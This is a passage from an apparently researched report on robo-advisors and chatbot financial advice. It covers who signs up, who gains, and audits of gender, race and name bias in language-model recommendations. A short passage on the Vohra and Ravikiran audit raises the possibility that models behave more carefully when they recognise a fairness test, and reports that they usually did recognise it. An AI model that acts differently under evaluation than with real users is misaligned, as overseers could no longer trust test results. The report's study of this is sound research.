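Distrust is also poor protection if people can't tell which advice to refuse. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers judged images with the help of AI recommendations. Some followed the recommendations about 14% less often, and their accuracy improved by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 23.8 for the rest. The study then simulated the other workers ignoring a random 14% of the advice they had taken, and their improvement fell to 20.4 points. The wary workers had done no better than chance at choosing what to ignore, and they lost benefit roughly in proportion to the advice they refused.

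### Who would join next

In the first example, doubling B's uptake to 0.30 would double its average gain to 0.90 only if the newcomers gained as much as the people who already follow the advice, and often they would not. Suppose the present followers gain 3 points because they had the most to gain, and the average gain if everybody in B followed the advice would be only 2. The non-followers would then gain about 1.8 each on average, and doubling uptake would raise B's average gain to about 0.72.

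Yu and Elwert treat this as a separate source of inequality, which they call selection. Two groups can have the same uptake, and the same average benefit if everyone took part, and still have different results, because in one group the people who sign up are those who would benefit most. In the u × d accounting, selection is part of d and isn't shown separately, since d covers only followers.

Newcomers can also gain more than existing users. In *The Demand for Effective Charter Schools*, Walters (2018) found that Boston's charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, raised the achievement of disadvantaged students most, though advantaged students were keener to attend. Among otherwise similar students, those less inclined to apply also stood to gain more. If AI advisors work the same way, the people who distrust them most could have the most to gain from using them.

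The direction can even depend on which outcome is measured. *Marginal treatment effects in the absence of instrumental variables* (2024) examined Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor children. The children most likely to enrol gained the most in later wages, but the pattern was reversed for years of schooling. There is no good reason to assume either direction for financial advice, because a person who has never used a robo-advisor may have nothing to invest or may have $20,000 sitting in a current account.

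### Percentages and dollars

The example measures gains in percentage points, which doesn't show how much money each group has. *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) reports that median net worth in 2025 was $332,100 for white households, $79,600 for Hispanic households and $36,800 for Black households. If the invented gains applied to all of a household's wealth, the median white household would gain $996 a year at group A's 0.30%, and the median Black household would gain $166 at group B's 0.45%. The dollar gap between them would widen by about $830 a year, even though the gap in returns narrows.

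For B to gain as many dollars as A, the break-even uptake has to account for the difference in wealth. White median wealth is about nine times Black median wealth, so even if the advice is three times as valuable to members of B, 0.30 × 1/3 × 9, or 90%, of them would have to follow it.

The gap looks more favourable as a ratio. If the two households' wealth otherwise grew at the same rate, 30 years of these gains would reduce the ratio of the white household's wealth to the Black household's from about 9.0 to about 8.6. The dollar gap matters more for what each family can buy, and the ratio for whether the poorer one is catching up. Real gains would be smaller, because robo-advisors don't manage homes and other assets that make up much of a household's net worth.

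The wealth gap also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Between 2022 and 2025, the gap between white and Black median wealth grew by $32,500, as Black median wealth fell by a quarter and white median wealth rose. An effect of $830 a year would be too small to detect among changes that large, so we can't judge AI advisors by whether the gap grows or shrinks.

### What a real case requires

To find out whether unequal trust in a particular AI advisor widens or narrows a gap, researchers would need to know:

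- the share of each group that follows the advice, preferably from account records rather than questions about trust
- what followers in each group gain over their own alternative, after fees
- how much of the difference in uptake comes from distrust, and how much from cost, access or never having heard of the service
- what the people most likely to join next would gain
- how much money each group has at stake

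Surveys can measure use fairly well, but the gain per follower is much harder to measure because nobody sees what a follower would have earned without the advisor. Estimating it takes a randomised experiment or a difference-in-differences study, and the estimate has to be precise as well as unbiased. Suppose a study put group B's gain per follower at 3 points, with a margin of error of 2. With uptake at 0.15, B's average gain could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.75 points. Group A's gain of 0.30 lies inside that range, so we could not tell from the study whether the gap had narrowed or widened.

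## Who gained when automated investment advice reached ordinary savers?

Usually only the company that runs a robo-advisor knows who signed up and what investments they held before, so the best studies of who gains rely on data from firms with a stake in the findings. Wealthfront, Vanguard and the French asset manager Amundi have all shared data with economists. Their customers range from employees with a few hundred euros in a savings plan to retirees with close to a million dollars.

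### Wealthfront lowers its minimum

Reher and Sokolinski tracked the weekly deposits of 9,702 Wealthfront clients from December 2014 to February 2016. Wealthfront cut its minimum account from $5,000 to $500 in July 2015. They sorted clients by liquid assets, such as savings, shares, funds and retirement accounts, and compared them with the American population. They defined the middle class as the second and third fifths of the population, who had between $1,000 and $42,000 in liquid assets.

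About 15% of the clients who joined before the minimum investment was cut to $500 were middle class, compared with about 31% of those who joined afterwards. The number of wealthier people joining did not fall. Reher and Sokolinski estimate that the cut roughly doubled the number of middle-class clients and raised the total number of clients by 13%. The poorest fifth of Americans still did not join. They had less than $1,000 each, so $500 was more than half of their wealth.

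Among people who had tried Wealthfront's free portfolio tool, the cut raised the middle class's chance of becoming clients by 10.6 percentage points relative to wealthier people, according to a difference-in-differences estimate. The estimate from client records alone is larger, about 15 points, but those records leave out people who considered Wealthfront and decided against it.

The $5,000 minimum seems to have kept some middle-class savers out. More than half of the middle-class clients who joined before it fell started with exactly $5,000, which suggests that some put in more than they wanted. A preference for round numbers would not explain why this bunching disappeared as soon as the minimum fell, when most new middle-class clients started with less. The drop was about 50% larger among people with $1,000 to $6,000 than among those with $6,000 to $42,000, which also suggests that the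 minimum was the obstacle.

Wealthfront spent about $3 million on advertising in the month before the cut, but more of the money went to richer areas, and the middle-class response was no stronger where Wealthfront advertised more. Its nearest competitors, Betterment and Personal Capital, kept gaining clients, so Wealthfront's new clients probably did not come from them. In the eight months or so after the cut, 98% of new clients kept their accounts open and 71% added money.

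### How much better off were the new clients?

Reher and Sokolinski estimated the gain by comparing 1,913 portfolios that people had loaded into the free tool with the portfolios Wealthfront would have chosen for the same people. People who managed their own money mostly held individual stocks and actively managed funds. Wealthfront's portfolios had an expected return about 2 percentage points higher, and much less risk from betting on particular companies. According to Sharma's *Robo Advisors*, a summary from the business school where Reher works, their Sharpe ratio (the expected return above a safe rate, divided by volatility) was 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the self-managed portfolios.

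Reher and Sokolinski then built a model of people who earn, save and invest over a working life, and who can choose Wealthfront's portfolio only if they can meet the minimum. They measured the benefit of the lower minimum as the percentage by which people's spending would have to rise, in every year of their lives, to make them equally well off under the old rule. In the model, the satisfaction from a year's spending C is proportional to −1 ÷ C³, so a bad year hurts more than an equally good year helps. Raising spending by a proportion q in every year divides lifetime satisfaction V by (1 + q)³. The gain is therefore

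q = (V with a $5,000 minimum ÷ V with a $500 minimum)^(1/3) − 1.

For example, if V rises from −100 to −97.7, q is about 0.8%. The average gain for new middle-class clients was 0.77%, or about $310 a year for someone who spends $40,000.

People over 55 gained 1.68% from Wealthfront's cut to its $5,000 minimum, while people aged 35 or under gained 0.58%. Both groups were about equally likely to join because of the cut, but it mattered more to older people because they had less time to save $5,000. In the model, a typical 25-year-old below the old minimum would have reached it after about 3% of their remaining working life, or little more than a year, while a 55-year-old would have needed about half of theirs. People with $1,000 to $6,000 also gained more (1.21%) than those with $6,000 to $42,000 (0.52%). In the u × d accounting, the gain per follower was highest among older people with little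 money, who are also among the least likely to trust AI.

Reher and Sokolinski removed one feature of Wealthfront's portfolios at a time to see where the gain came from. They also changed their assumption about what clients would have held otherwise.

| Version of the model | Gain in lifetime spending |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.77% |
| Wealthfront diversifies no better than clients do | 0.23% |
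| Wealthfront holds no more bonds than clients do | 0.20% |
| Wealthfront has the same exposure to the stock market as clients do | 0.72% |
| Wealthfront ignores the client's age | 0.34% |
| Wealthfront ignores the client's wealth | 0.37% |
| Client would otherwise hold a US stock index fund | 0.72% |
| Client would otherwise hold a target-date fund | 0.23% |

Many workplace pensions offer target-date funds, a kind of lifecycle fund. Savers who would otherwise hold one gain less than a third as much from Wealthfront as those who pick their own stocks. The benefit therefore depends heavily on what other investments a saver has access to.

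The large gain over a stock index fund comes mostly from bonds, and depends on the bond returns assumed in the model. Reher and Sokolinski used average returns from 1960 to 2017, so a few lucky years after 2015 did not inflate their result. But bondholders in the later part of that period profited from a long fall in interest rates, which may not happen again.

A gain of $310 a year also seems high for the amounts involved. In *Discussion of "Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management"*, Reuter (2022) was puzzled that a median investment of $2,000, out of about $18,000 in liquid assets, could produce the 2% gain estimated in an earlier draft. The published estimate is less than half as large, but the same doubt applies. The model assumes that people who join Wealthfront hold all their risky investments there for as long as they stay. Real clients' later deposits were typically much smaller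 than their first, and nobody knows whether they ever moved the rest of their savings. Reher and Sokolinski think their estimate is too low, because people in the model save faster than real people and would soon have reached $5,000 anyway. These errors work in opposite directions, and it is unclear which is larger.

Sharma's summary compares the gain to a 5% pay rise, which is hard to reconcile with 0.77%, so the smaller figure is preferable.

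### Other obstacles besides the minimum

In the model, everyone would want Wealthfront's portfolio if there were no minimum. Yet more than a decade after Wealthfront cut its minimum, only about 8% of Americans use a robo-advisor, according to Carman and Cook. The model reproduces how wealth is distributed among Wealthfront's clients, but not how few people become clients. Other obstacles must remain. Distrust could be one, and many people have never heard of robo-advisors.

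Reher and Sokolinski did not measure trust. They compared the same people before and after the cut in the account minimum, so lasting differences in how much people trust a robo-advisor cancel out. Reuter points out that the clients in their data already knew about robo-advisors, trusted them and expected to benefit. He suggests that distrust of algorithms among other middle-class savers could limit how many gain from lower minimums.

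Lower minimums could widen the gap in uptake between groups with different levels of trust. Suppose 30% of one group and 15% of another would trust a robo-advisor, and that in each group 60% of people can afford a $5,000 minimum and 90% can afford a $500 one. If trust and savings are unrelated, lowering the minimum raises potential uptake from 18% to 27% in the more trusting group and from 9% to 13.5% in the less trusting one. Potential uptake grows by half in both groups, but the gap widens from 9 to 13.5 percentage points.

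The data also did not include race. Because Black and Hispanic households have much less wealth than white households on average, the old minimum probably excluded a larger share of them and the cut let in a larger share. They are also more likely to be among the poorest fifth, who did not join. Black respondents' higher use of robo-advisors in Carman and Cook's survey is consistent with lower minimums having helped, but the survey did not record when people signed up.

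### A robo-advisor in French savings plans

In *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, Bianchi and Brière (2026) studied a robo-advisor that, unlike Wealthfront's, leaves investment decisions to the user. Many French employers pay part of their staff's earnings into savings plans, and employees divide the money among a fixed menu of funds. In August 2017 Amundi introduced a robo-advisor for the plans it manages. Users answer questions about their risk tolerance, financial knowledge and how long they expect to invest, and the software proposes a mix of the same funds. Users who accept can still change their investments at any time, and the software emails them if their portfolio drifts too far from the target.

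Bianchi and Brière used real data to multiply each group's uptake by its gain per user (u × d). They compared men with women, people aged 36 with people aged 54, and people who had €845 in their plan with people who had €16,800. Returns are annual percentages after fees, and gains are in percentage points.

| | Women | Men | Age 36 | Age 54 | €845 | €16,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return before | 1.90 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 2.25 | 0.74 | 3.01 |
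| Uptake in the sample | 37% | 42% | 41% | 39% | 45% | 35% |
| Gain per user | 1.97 | 2.86 | 3.31 | 2.08 | 3.45 | 2.03 |
| Average gain | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.71 |
| Return after | 2.63 | 3.06 | 2.87 | 3.06 | 2.29 | 3.72 |

Before the robo-advisor, women earned slightly more than men. Men then gained 0.48 points more than women, which left women 0.43 points behind. The gap between older and younger investors shrank by 74%, from 0.74 points to 0.19, and the gap between large and small accounts shrank by 37%, from 2.27 to 1.43. These gaps changed even though the software took no account of anyone's sex, age or wealth when it made recommendations.

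### Uptake, recommendations and rebalancing

Bianchi and Brière looked for differences in whether people signed up, what the software recommended to them, and how their portfolios changed afterwards.

Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to sign up. The gap was about 2 points when the software proposed no increase in equity (shares and share funds), but about 4.5 points when it did. Kitagawa's method multiplies the difference in uptake by the average gain per user, which gives 0.05 × 2.4, or 0.12 points. That is about a quarter of the 0.48-point shift in favour of men, and the rest comes from men's larger gain per user. Bianchi and Brière did not measure trust, but even if distrust explained all of women's lower uptake, it would account for only about a quarter of the shift. Uptake explains about a third of the narrowing between large and small accounts and a tenth of the narrowing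 between age groups.

The software recommended about 5 points less equity to women than to men, because women reported less tolerance for risk and less financial knowledge. Before signing up, women and men had held about the same proportion of equity. Afterward, men raised theirs by 5.4 points and women by 2.4. Younger users raised theirs by 7.9 points and older users by 0.7. People with small accounts raised theirs by 6.8 points and people with large ones by 2.6.

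Whether women received worse advice depends on what the questionnaire measured. If women were less comfortable with risk, a safer portfolio suited them, and lower returns were a reasonable trade-off. But Bianchi and Brière suggest that women may have given lower answers because they were less confident about their financial knowledge. In that case, they got lower returns because they lacked confidence. Women had previously chosen as much equity as men, which supports this explanation, though many employees pay little attention to their savings plans, so their old portfolios may not show what they wanted.

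The last stage is rebalancing. To separate its effect from the gain from switching to the recommended portfolio on the first day, Bianchi and Brière looked at 1,295 people who had completed the questionnaire and declined the service, but whose equity share was already within 5 percentage points of the recommendation. The software would have changed little for these people on the first day, so any later advantage that users had over them should come from rebalancing. By this measure, rebalancing accounted for 52% of men's gain and 31% of women's, and for 60% of the gain for small accounts and 28% for large ones.

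These percentages are less informative than they look. Together with the gains per user, they imply that switching portfolios on the first day was worth about 1.4 points to men and women, younger and older people, and small and large accounts alike. That is hard to reconcile with younger users' equity rising 11 times as much as older users' did. The similarity probably comes from the regressions, which account for months that were good for all investors but not for months that were better for one group than another. Replacing the comparison group with the 1,295 people therefore lowers the estimated gain by about the same amount for everyone. The results suggest that rebalancing helped users on average, but they are weak evidence that it helped men more than women.

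### How large were the French effects?

The uptake figures of around 40% result from how Bianchi and Brière built their sample. By November 2018, Amundi had offered the robo-advisor to 646,884 employees. About 190,000 showed interest and began the process, and 14,635 subscribed, which is 2.3% of those offered it. Bianchi and Brière studied the subscribers along with 20,000 people chosen at random from those who had shown interest but not subscribed. This gave them enough users to compare, but it made uptake in the sample about 18 times higher than among everyone with access.

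The effects on the gaps are therefore also about 18 times too large for the whole workforce. After dividing by 18, the 0.48-point shift between men and women becomes about 0.03 points, the gap between older and younger investors shrinks by about 4% instead of 74%, and the gap between large and small accounts shrinks by about 2% instead of 37%. This rough correction assumes that employees who never showed interest started with the same gaps as those who did. The published figures are better read as an estimate of what could happen if about four in ten people used such a service.

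The figures also depend on the market. Bianchi and Brière tracked returns until June 2021, when stocks had mostly been rising, and did not adjust them for risk. Men's equity share rose 3 points more than women's. That gives men an advantage of 0.3 points in a year when stocks beat the other funds by 10 points, and women an advantage of 0.6 points in a year when stocks trail by 20. A long slump could have reversed part of the gender gap, and the young would have lost more than the old. But even in the good year, the extra equity explains only about a third of the 0.89-point difference between men's and women's gains per user, so something else must have contributed, such as the choice of funds or the kind of people who signed up.

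People chose whether to subscribe, so users may have differed from non-users in unmeasured ways. Some of their gains would probably have happened anyway. Users with earlier returns of around 0.2% gained 5.95 points, while those who had earned 8.7% gained 1.17. Investors tend to do better after an unusually bad year, with or without a robo-advisor.

Brière works for Amundi, which sells the service, although she and Bianchi declare no material interest in the results. They report that the product opened a gap between men and women, which a company would not want to advertise, so the connection does not seem to have kept unfavorable findings out of the paper. It may still have affected which questions they could ask, and other researchers cannot easily check private records.

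### Wealthier savers at Vanguard

Clients of the third company, Vanguard, were much richer. In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) studied more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard and signed up between 2015 and 2017 for its robo-advisor with human support. Greig and colleagues studied the same service. These clients' median portfolio was worth $407,652, more than the median net worth of white American households in 2025, including their homes.

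The algorithm changed what these clients held:

- Index funds rose from 46% to 81% of their portfolios.
- Foreign funds rose from 11% to 31%.
- Bonds rose from 25% to 39%.
- Cash and similar holdings fell from 19% to 2%.

Equity hardly changed. Vanguard clients' Sharpe ratios rose by 16.1% because their portfolios' volatility fell by 15.8% while expected returns fell only slightly. Lower risk does not make a family richer on average, so this kind of gain would do little to widen the gap in average wealth between these clients and everyone else.

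The service also made investing more expensive. The average cost of the clients' funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10% a year, but Vanguard charged up to 0.30% for the advice, so the total rose to about 0.40%. The increase was about $690 a year on the median portfolio. Rossi and Utkus estimate that clients saved six hours a year, worth about $450, and clients also received a financial plan.

Clients gained most if they had previously held a lot of cash, few index funds and few foreign investments. Rossi and Utkus found this by using machine learning to compare 14 client characteristics, the most important of which described people's portfolios rather than their personal traits. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) also found that badly diversified investors benefited most from an older kind of robo-advisor. People who adopted it resembled other customers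 in age and similar traits, but had more money and traded more.

At Vanguard, the people with the most to gain were also the most likely to sign up and the least likely to leave. In France, investors with low equity and low returns were only slightly more likely to subscribe. The difference may come from Vanguard's human advisors, who explained the plan to each client before the client joined. It may also come from the clients themselves, who already invested hundreds of thousands of dollars on their own.

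Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal because clients decided when to join. Someone who had just retired or inherited money might have moved out of cash anyway. However, clients could not have known exactly which portfolio the algorithm would choose, so most of the change in their holdings probably came from the service. Utkus worked for Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi has access to the data as an unpaid consultant to the company.

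The benefits last only as long as people stay, and Greig and colleagues found that some of Vanguard's clients left more often after the market fell. *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (Rossi, 2023) shows that these were mainly newer clients. Among newer clients whose human advisor was worse at retaining people, departures rose from 0.30% to 0.52% a month. The increase among longer-standing clients with such advisors was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Wealthfront's new clients had no human advisor, and the study of them ended after eight months, so it is unclear how many would have stayed through a crash.

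### Do people follow a chatbot's portfolio?

Chatbot users have to carry out the advice themselves, and people often ignore advice. Rossi and Utkus cite a study in which researchers offered unbiased advice to German investors and very few followed it.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. In spring 2024, participants divided an imaginary pension among 11 products, then saw an AI-recommended portfolio and could change their choice. They received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won, which was larger the better their final portfolio did in a simulation.

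Choi and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of two recommendations. The aggressive one came from GPT-4 Turbo and put half the pension into two high-risk products. The conservative one came from GPT-4o and put 40% into the two safest. Both models had the same information about the products. Participants knew that the advice came from AI, but not which model produced it.

To measure how far people followed the advice, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). People who saw the aggressive advice scored 0.37 higher than people who saw the conservative advice (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), so participants clearly followed the advice, but only in part. The recommendations differed by 40 percentage points in the share put into high-risk products, while participants' final portfolios differed by about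 14. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

Of the 400 participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved toward the advice they had seen, on average about halfway. The advice mainly changed how much risk people took. Those who saw the aggressive portfolio had higher expected returns and higher volatility than those who saw the conservative one, but their Sharpe ratios were no better or worse.

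Because this advice influences people so much, two savers in the same position could end up with quite different risks if they used different chatbots or asked the same one on different days. When Choi and colleagues made the same request to each model 100 times, GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times and GPT-4o gave its most common one only 16 times. These models are more than two years old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

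The experiment found no difference between men and women, or between people above and below 45, in how closely they followed the advice. This does not contradict the French results, because everyone in the experiment received advice without having to sign up, and the advice did not depend on their answers to a questionnaire. The experiment was also too small to rule out modest differences. On average, the distance between participants' portfolios and the recommended ones fell by 0.11, from 0.52. The margin of error on the difference between men and women was about 0.03, so one sex could have moved about a quarter further than the other without the experiment detecting it.

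Confidence made more difference. After the task, 27% of participants believed their original portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% were right. Those who were wrong moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others, though they changed their portfolios just as much in other directions. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs only after people had made their decisions, so some may have been justifying their choices.

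The experiment had no group that received advice from a human and no group that revised its choices without advice, so it cannot show whether people trusted AI more or less than a professional, or whether the AI improved their decisions. Its closest measure of trust was an index of attitudes toward AI products, on which participants averaged about 51 points. People who scored 10 points higher closed about 0.02 more of the distance to the AI's advice, roughly a fifth of the average movement. However, participants answered the attitude questions after seeing the advice, so some may have liked AI better because the advice had seemed sensible.

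## Is the advice equally good for every community?

In Choi and colleagues' experiment, most of the Korean employees who saw an AI's portfolio moved their own choices toward it, on average about halfway, whether it was risky or cautious. People who follow advice that readily benefit only if the advice suits them, and a chatbot might advise one group well and another badly. Human advisors, who are the alternative for some people, don't treat everyone alike either.

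### What human advisors recommend

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors posing as clients to financial advisors whom ordinary customers can reach through a bank, brokerage or advisory firm. Some auditors had habits that earn advisors money, such as chasing funds that had recently done well, while others had investments that earn advisors little, such as a very cheap index fund. The advisors encouraged the chasing and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients whose portfolios were already cheap and well diversified. Such advisors normally earn fees on what they sell rather than on how the client's portfolio performs, according to *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief by ideas42, which worked on the study.

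Women often get worse advice than men. In *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues sent men and women posing as clients to all 65 local advisory firms in Hong Kong. Financial planning firms were more likely to tell women to buy only individual securities, or only local ones. Such a portfolio adds risk without raising the expected return, so this is poor advice whatever the client's tolerance for risk. Women who came across as confident and willing to take risks were especially likely to get this advice. Securities firms treated men and women alike.

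*Gender differences in financial advice*, which draws on minutes from about 27,000 real meetings, found that advisors recommended funds with higher costs to women, even after accounting for risk, and less often gave women a rebate on the upfront fee for the same fund. Women with more financial aptitude rejected the recommendations more often, but men with more aptitude did not.

Advisors also tend to recommend what they own themselves. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) found this in an experiment with professional advisors, although older and more experienced ones did it less. Clients whose lives differ most from their advisor's stand to lose the most from this. Some advisors also commit misconduct, and *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) cites research by Egan and colleagues in which clients' exposure to it differed substantially between demographic groups. But most research on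 the advice itself compares men with women, so there is little evidence on how advisors treat otherwise similar Black, Hispanic and white clients.

### Changing one word in the question

In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) asked 33 language models from five companies for investment advice, changing only the word "man" to "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds than men. The gap appeared across companies and in both newer and older models.

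If stocks return 5 points a year more than bonds, holding 1.8 points less equity lowers a woman's expected return by 0.09 points a year. Over 30 years at about 6%, that leaves a lump sum roughly 2.5% smaller. A human advisor who moves a client from an index fund charging 0.1% to an active fund charging 1% lowers the return by 0.9 points a year, ten times as much. So a biased chatbot could still be the better choice for a woman whose alternative is an advisor like the ones in Mullainathan and colleagues' audit.

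Real men and women don't ask identical questions, though. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 950 American adults to write their own requests for help with spending and investing. They gave the requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of people who followed its answers every year. The advice was mostly better than what respondents were actually doing. Virtually all the simulated people had savings above $10,000 by age 30, and nearly all owned diversified stock funds.

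Some groups did better than others, even though every simulation used the same incomes, job losses and market returns. Answers to women's requests led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than answers to men's, mainly because they recommended putting 2.9 percentage points less in equity. Requests from people who got at least one of five basic financial questions wrong also led to about 4% less wealth. The shortfall was nearly 6% for people who had never asked AI about money, because the answers to their requests recommended saving less.

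Men wrote more about stocks, and women more about debt and safe accounts such as certificates of deposit. To separate the effect of what people asked from the model's response to their gender, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. They did the same with race. The table shows the effect on the recommended share of diversified stock funds in one year's advice, in percentage points.

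| Comparison | From what the person wrote | From the added label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | −0.96 | −0.54 | −1.50 |
| Black against white | +0.66 | +0.03 | +0.69 |
| Asian against white | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.81 |

About a third of the gender gap came from the label alone. Adding "I am Black" made almost no difference, with a margin of error of about 0.35 points. Requests written by Black respondents led to recommendations of slightly more stock than those written by white respondents. Choukhmane and colleagues had no data on Hispanic respondents. They warn that developers may train their models not to react to statements like "I am Black", so a model might still respond to a name or a way of speaking.

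Chance affects the answer to any single question more than gender does. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same request five times, the recommended stock share had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, more than four times the total gender gap in the table. But a gap that always points the same way adds up for someone who asks again every year, even though the random differences partly cancel out.

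### When the chatbot knows more about the client

The gender gap shrank but did not disappear when Foltyn and Olsson gave the models more information about the investor. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* supplied a complete profile, including income, goal, risk tolerance and years until the client needs the money. It presented 1,000 invented investors to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each, and had the models choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks.

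The recommended portfolio depended mostly on the investor's risk tolerance and time horizon. Gender made no detectable difference for GPT 5.5 or Gemini, but Claude recommended somewhat riskier portfolios to women than to men, the reverse of the usual pattern. Ethnicity made no detectable difference for GPT 5.5 or Claude, but Gemini was slightly more cautious with non-white investors. For a 45-year-old man with an income of $300,000 and a moderate tolerance for risk, Gemini had a 37% probability of recommending the riskiest portfolio if he was white and 27% to 29% if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian. He was close to the border between two portfolios, where differences show up most.

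The choice of chatbot mattered more than the client's ethnicity. When the client was white, Gemini recommended the riskiest portfolio 37% of the time, Claude 17% and GPT 5.5 4%. The study could have missed modest effects of ethnicity. For GPT 5.5, it could reliably detect only differences at least about as large as that between 30% and 43%.

A test of free chatbots in August 2025 found larger and less consistent differences. Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini gave seven chatbots the same three household scenarios and changed only the race and gender of the person asking (Quartz, 2026). For a low-risk investor with $300,000, DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds if the household was African American and 30% if it was white. Meta AI instead recommended the most stock to the African American household. DeepSeek's 45-point gap is much wider than the ordinary variation Choukhmane and colleagues found in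 GPT-5.2, but one or two odd answers are likely when seven chatbots each answer several questions. The recommended emergency fund ranged from $19,500 to $37,500 across the chatbots.

ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, according to the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*. Chatterjee suggests that the models may reflect an expectation that a minority man would take longer to find a new job. If that expectation is right, the larger fund is sensible, and identical advice would leave him short. But the larger fund also costs him about $50 a year for every $1,000 he keeps in cash, if stocks return 5 percentage points more than cash. An audit can show that advice differs between groups, but judging whether it is worse requires knowing what each person needs. The same applies to the advice of the French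 robo-advisor that recommended less equity to women.

A chatbot's answer can also depend on facts the user never gave. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, an older model, to invented Indian clients who differed in gender, caste, education and other traits. When clients differed only in gender, the answers implied that men started with 60% more resources than women and had 47% more after taking the advice. Adding the client's district reduced the gap after advice to 8%. Answers to women leaned toward cautious saving and basic financial education, while answers to men leaned toward investment and starting a business. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which models more often told women to educate themselves or consult a professional.

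Clients who don't mention their gender may still get biased advice. In *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer told ChatGPT only the client's profession, and it gave people in stereotypically feminine jobs less risky recommendations in simpler and more patronising language. Giving the chatbot relevant numbers seems to work better than hiding one's identity, but people who know little about money are less likely to know which numbers matter.

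### Names and dialect

Newer models appear to treat names more evenly. *What's in a Name?* audited GPT-4 and other models of its time by asking for advice about a named person in situations such as buying a car, and names common among Black women got the worst results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a similar test on five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using job applications, consumer credit files and emergency patients that differed only in name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race or gender.

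This good news calls for caution because models may behave more carefully in a test than with a customer. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what an obvious version of the test was for, the models identified it as a check for fairness or bias in 89% of answers. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also ran a disguised version, which the models rarely identified, and again found no significant differences. But that version was precise enough to rule out a small penalty only for job applications, not for credit.

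A name is also a weaker signal than the way a person writes. African American English has its own grammar, such as the "be" in "he be walking", which marks a habit. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* cites research showing that models often perform measurably worse on this dialect, and that African American users of AI writing tools can find them alienating. None of the financial audits varied the dialect of the request, so chatbots that treat "Lakisha" and "Emily" alike might still misunderstand a question about an overdraft written in African American English.

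### Questions about debt and benefits

Households with nothing to invest need answers about debts, fees and benefits. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 1,800 questions they wrote from 27 real credit card agreements, covering issuers with more than 80% of outstanding US balances. The models answered between 69% and 79% of the questions correctly, counting answers within 5% of the right figure as correct. GPT-5 scored 77%, or 79% when it wrote a program to do the calculation. Newer models may well do better.

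Hiray and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B, one of the strongest models. Of these, 35 used the wrong formula or rule, 27 missed a condition, and only 7 contained a calculation error. The odds of a correct answer were about 74% lower on questions that required comparing amounts.

One agreement shows why such mistakes affect people with small balances. It sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, so a chatbot that overlooks the $15 rule gets the payment wrong only for balances below $750. On a balance of $400, it would calculate a payment of $8, and the customer would pay $7 too little and probably owe a late fee. Hiray and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-120B did worse on agreements for store cards and for cards aimed at people with limited credit.

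Cardholder agreements are hard for people to understand too. Most require the reading level of a college graduate, and fewer than a third of American adults can answer basic questions about compound interest, inflation and spreading risk. For a cardholder who would otherwise guess, an answer that is right three times out of four is probably an improvement. The models also did better on questions in the first person, which is how customers ask.

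Much less is known about advice on public benefits. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, published in February 2026, found no standard test of how well language models answer people's questions about government services, and tried to provide one. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of the American food assistance programme SNAP, mentions a randomised trial in which caseworkers answered factual questions better with a chatbot's help when the chatbot was accurate. Caseworkers know the rules well enough to catch some errors, so the trial is weak evidence about applicants who use a chatbot alone.

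### What automated lending suggests about race

The best evidence on race and automation in finance comes from lending. Lending differs from advice because a customer cannot ignore a lender's decision, but in both cases software takes over work in which human prejudice can do harm.

In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government backed more than $800 billion in loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders processed the applications, but the government guaranteed every loan, so lenders couldn't cite default risk as a reason to turn away Black owners. The firm's payroll determined the size of the loan. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans made by fintech lenders, whose systems were the most automated, compared with 6.2% at the four largest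 banks and 3.3% at small banks.

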